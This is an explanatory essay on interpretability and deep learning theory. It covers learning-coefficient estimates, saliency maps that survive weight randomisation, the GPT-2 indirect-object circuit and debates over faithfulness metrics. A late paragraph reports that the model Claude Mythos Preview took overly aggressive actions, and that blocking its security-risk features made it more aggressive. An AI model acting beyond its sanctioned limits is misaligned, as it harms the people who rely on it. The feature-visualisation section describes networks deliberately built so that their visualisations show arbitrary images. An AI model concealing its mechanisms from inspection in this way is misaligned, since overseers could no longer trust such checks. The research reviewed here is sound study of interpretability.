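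These curves are also open to a technical doubt, because the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by using a strong enough pull, but stability doesn't show what an estimate means away from a minimum. Furman and Lau avoided the problem in linear networks by treating the partly trained network's own outputs as the correct answers, which makes its current weights a minimum. Their estimates rose each time the network learned another mode, though these steps were also plainly visible in the training loss.

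### Single heads and changes in the data

A single LLC for a whole network can't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures the LLC of one attention head at a time, in the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' LLCs followed similar curves early in training, then diverged. By the end, induction heads and heads that match brackets had lower LLCs than heads that had memorised particular sequences of tokens. This agrees with the idea that a low LLC indicates a simple rule, although researchers needed other methods to establish what the heads do.

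The same paper also changes the data used for the estimate while keeping the network fixed. A head that specialises in computer code, for instance, could have a different reading on code than on ordinary text.

Susceptibilities extend this approach. In physics, a susceptibility is how much an average quantity, such as the magnetisation of iron, changes per small change in an outside condition, such as a weak magnetic field. For a network, the outside conditions are the training data. If one percentage point more code in the data raised the average reading for a head from 3.0 to 3.2, its susceptibility to code would be 0.2 per percentage point. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect the data to a network's internal structure.

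### Simple for which model?

Lau and colleagues found signs that the settings of gradient descent affect the LLC. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have shown this difference.

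It would be easy to conclude that networks learn simple functions because training favours a low LLC. Skalse objected in 2023 that this explanation is circular, because the LLC measures how simple a function is for a particular model, not how simple it is in general. Lau and colleagues agree, and give an example with one weight *w* between 0 and 1:

*f*(*x*) = *w*⁸ · *f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸) · *f*₂(*x*).

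Let *f*₁ copy its input and *f*₂ be a huge random lookup table. If the table is the correct function, the best weight is 0 and the loss near it grows as *w*¹⁶, which gives an LLC of 1/16. If copying is correct, the best weight is 1 and the loss near it grows roughly as (1 − *w*)², which gives an LLC of 1/2. By this measure the random table is simpler than copying. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived and hope that the LLC tracks a more general kind of simplicity in real neural networks, but that would have to be derived from the architecture.

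The free energy formula implies a more limited claim that avoids the circularity. If two algorithms fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data should favour the one with the lower LLC, however complicated it looks to a person. Grokking is a natural test case because memorising and generalising circuits can both fit the training set, and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to it. *Patterning* uses the same principle, targeting the LLC to influence which algorithm a network learns. Researchers can therefore test the claim by first calculating or estimating both coefficients, then choosing data that reverse their order and checking whether newly trained networks switch algorithms.

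## Detailed observations that no theory has followed

Theorists took up induction heads and grokking within a few years, but many findings from interpretability research have prompted no theory of deep learning. Some of these findings were partly artifacts, so there was less to explain than the pictures suggested. Others held up when tested but described only how one model performs one task.

### Saliency maps of random networks

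A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

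They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network at all, produced pictures strikingly similar to the maps that failed.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so their maps can show an object's outline even when the network is random. For example, if an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) and the trained network's gradient is (2, −1, 3, −1), the map is (0, 0, 3, −1). If a random network's gradient is (−1, 2, −2, 2), the map is (0, 0, −2, 2). The signs are different, but both maps are blank where the image is blank, so both show the outline. In real networks, Adebayo and colleagues found that a bird remained visible in the maps after they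 had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the signed maps had dropped to zero almost immediately.

Later work narrowed the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the images. It put two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from a random network's. Its maps can therefore contain some information about the network. But on an ordinary photograph of one bird, nobody can tell by looking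 whether the outline in the map comes from the network or from the photograph.

### Feature visualisations that show anything

Feature visualisation, the method that produced images of curves for the curve detectors, optimises an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that defeat it. Suppose neuron *F* responds to feathers and neuron *D* to doughnuts. They added a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during optimisation. With a large constant *k*, their circuit works roughly like this:

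*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*) + ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*)).

On a photograph, *E* is 1, which pushes the doughnut term below zero, so *A* responds only to feathers. During feature visualisation, *E* is 0, so the feather term disappears and the optimised image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 such a circuit and could make the neurons' visualisations show any picture they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they used a different method to make the visualisations of all 512 neurons in a layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

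Few networks contain a deliberately planted circuit, so they also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network detects cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. They measured the similarity of activations on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

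Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. Feature visualisation finds the input where a neuron's activation is highest, but one can infer little about the rest of a function from its maximum. For example, *x*¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − *x*)¹⁰ both increase from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, but at *x* = 0.5 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. They prove that the same ambiguity affects neural networks in general, so someone who sees a neuron's visualisation cannot be sure how the neuron responds to other images.

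The proof covers the worst case, and the method may work better on trained neurons. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend it for exploration, combined with other methods, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Olah and colleagues used it this way on curve detectors, which also passed tests based on photographs, rotations and weights. The theory that followed from these failures, like the theory of absorption in sparse autoencoders, explains the methods rather than the networks.

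### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

A circuit in GPT-2 small is a better test of whether detailed observation leads to theory, because much of it has held up. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

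They worked backwards from the output with path patching, taking the replacement values from sentences that contain three unrelated names. This led them to 26 heads of seven types:

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records its position |
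| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went", which also reveals the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Lowers the logits of the names it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

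Together the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Part of the signal they pass along is a pointer to the repeated name's position, which nobody could have learned from the model's answers alone. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

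"Interpretability in the Wild" measured its circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model, so a high faithfulness score can't show that a circuit is complete.

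Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still agreed. The two agreed when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The account also omits the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running. The model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

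Wang and colleagues used the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. Since the circuit relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should confuse the model. When they inserted "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they inserted an extra "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

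### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that the 87% depends on seemingly minor choices. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered the scores.

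Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In practice the scores varied widely across prompts, so the circuit and the model disagree on many of them even when the average is good.

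Miller and colleagues then studied small transformers whose weights a program called Tracr had compiled from a known algorithm. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys this information, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs. Whether the connection belongs to the correct circuit therefore depends on the test. Three automatic search methods recovered the known circuit perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of test to define it and to find it.

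The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it is required to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the circuit for the indirect object task in a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A theorist who wanted to derive the circuit would have to choose among these three versions.

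### What carried over

The algorithm has generalised better than the list of heads. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same kinds of heads in the larger GPT-2 medium. They also gave the model a task in which a prompt describes, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and then asks for the pencil's colour. Of the 32 heads most important for either task, 25 were important for both. For the colour task, the model used heads that pass on which object the question is about, instead of inhibition heads.

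GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of these questions right, and its inhibition heads were active but didn't help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the indirect object task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the original circuit. This is good evidence that part of the circuit is a general mechanism for choosing among options in the prompt. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap, though. A circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small shares almost nothing with the indirect object circuit.

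Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the circuit through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, around the time the models learned the task. Individual heads later lost their roles to others while the algorithm stayed the same. Heads that suppress repeated words hurt GPT-2 small on this task because they make the right name less likely, but they help Pythia because they make the wrong name less likely.

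Hu and colleagues take such results as a sign that the algorithm, rather than the components, may be stable. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the algorithm would then be the phenomenon, and a list of 26 heads would be closer to data. A theory could also try to explain the common timing, although all these models come from one family and were trained with the same batch size, which may account for some of the agreement.

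### Why no theory predicts the circuit

No theory appears to derive the indirect object circuit from data and a learning rule. Simon and colleagues list observations that have stimulated theory, including induction heads, the waves in modular addition and the geometry of features. Elsewhere, they cite research on the indirect object circuit as an example of work that assumes a mechanism is confined to particular components.

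Existing theory covers the previous-token and induction heads in the indirect object circuit, but its proofs reduce the training data to a simple statistic, such as how much one token reveals about another. The indirect object task also depends on which words are names and who is likely to give something to whom, and nobody has a compact description of how these regularities occur in text. A theory of the whole circuit would also have to explain why the model inhibits the repeated name in this task but points directly to the right answer in the colour task.

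The behaviour also has very little effect on the average loss, which training reduces. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires such a choice, and the circuit raises the probability of the right name from 25% to 49%. The loss on that token falls by 0.67, but the average loss falls by only 0.00007. A theory could therefore predict the average loss accurately without accounting for the circuit.

### Biology, physics and evolution

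Simon and colleagues think this gap is natural. They compare interpretability with biology and learning mechanics with physics. A physicist can explain the flow of blood without deriving from the laws of motion that a human heart has four chambers. They expect a similar division in deep learning because functions with semantic content are hard to describe mathematically. As an example, they invite readers to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because such formulas are hard to write.

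The best reply is that a theorist doesn't have to write down the function. The circle of weekdays can be calculated from how strongly the days are associated in text, without specifying what a Tuesday is, so meaning can enter a theory through measured statistics. However, seven days in a fixed cycle are an unusually easy case, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Their comparison reasonably describes the present, but people could use it to excuse the absence of a theory for any observation unless theorists say beforehand which observations they expect to explain.

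Biology has a general theory in evolution, and Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can play the same role for deep learning. Naomi Saphra argued in 2022 that a trained network's mechanisms make sense only in light of its training. A structure may be left over from earlier in training, when it was useful, so someone who studies only the finished network could invent a purpose for it. The modular addition network, for example, had a sixth frequency that its later parts hardly used.

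One answer is that description often has to come before theory. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood more than two centuries before Darwin's theory of evolution, and theorists could not have derived how induction heads form before someone had described one. Explanations based on training can also be plausible but wrong. For example, Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as an explanation for backup heads, but it did not hold up in general.

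### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Other researchers doubt that a full explanation should be the goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, adopted what it called a pragmatic approach later in 2025. It would choose problems that matter for making AI safe, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before elaborate ones. The history of saliency maps supports this approach, since judging a method required a test it could fail, not just a convincing picture. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a wider loss of hope in any single technique during 2024 and 2025.

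Researchers in the ambitious camp still aim to explain networks completely. One of the main arguments for reverse engineering, given by Sharkey and colleagues, is that networks often don't use human concepts. Some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which a probe for fins would not have revealed. Intervening on labelled features without knowing their role can also backfire. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic found that features for security risks were active when its model Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they also contributed to its decisions to hold back.

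A pragmatist can answer that a practical test exposed this problem without a complete explanation of the model. The pragmatic turn still has a drawback for a theory of deep learning, because a team that needs a working monitor has little reason to ask why training produced the direction the monitor reads. But useful devices have prompted theory before. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped motivate it.

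In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott questioned whether mechanisms are the right level of study. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to an account of its parts that a person could follow. They preferred to study representations and behaviour from the top down. The indirect object circuit grows from 1,000 to 16,000 connections as the standard of faithfulness rises, which is the kind of result we would expect if they are right.

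Simon and colleagues respond to the general worry by arguing that deep learning needs study at the levels of physics, biology and psychology, with interpretability as the biology that connects the other two. The evidence from the indirect object task partly supports each side. Individual heads seem to be the wrong level for a general account, since they change while the algorithm persists. Yet researchers found that algorithm by intervening on heads, and they used it to choose which four heads to adjust to repair a different task.
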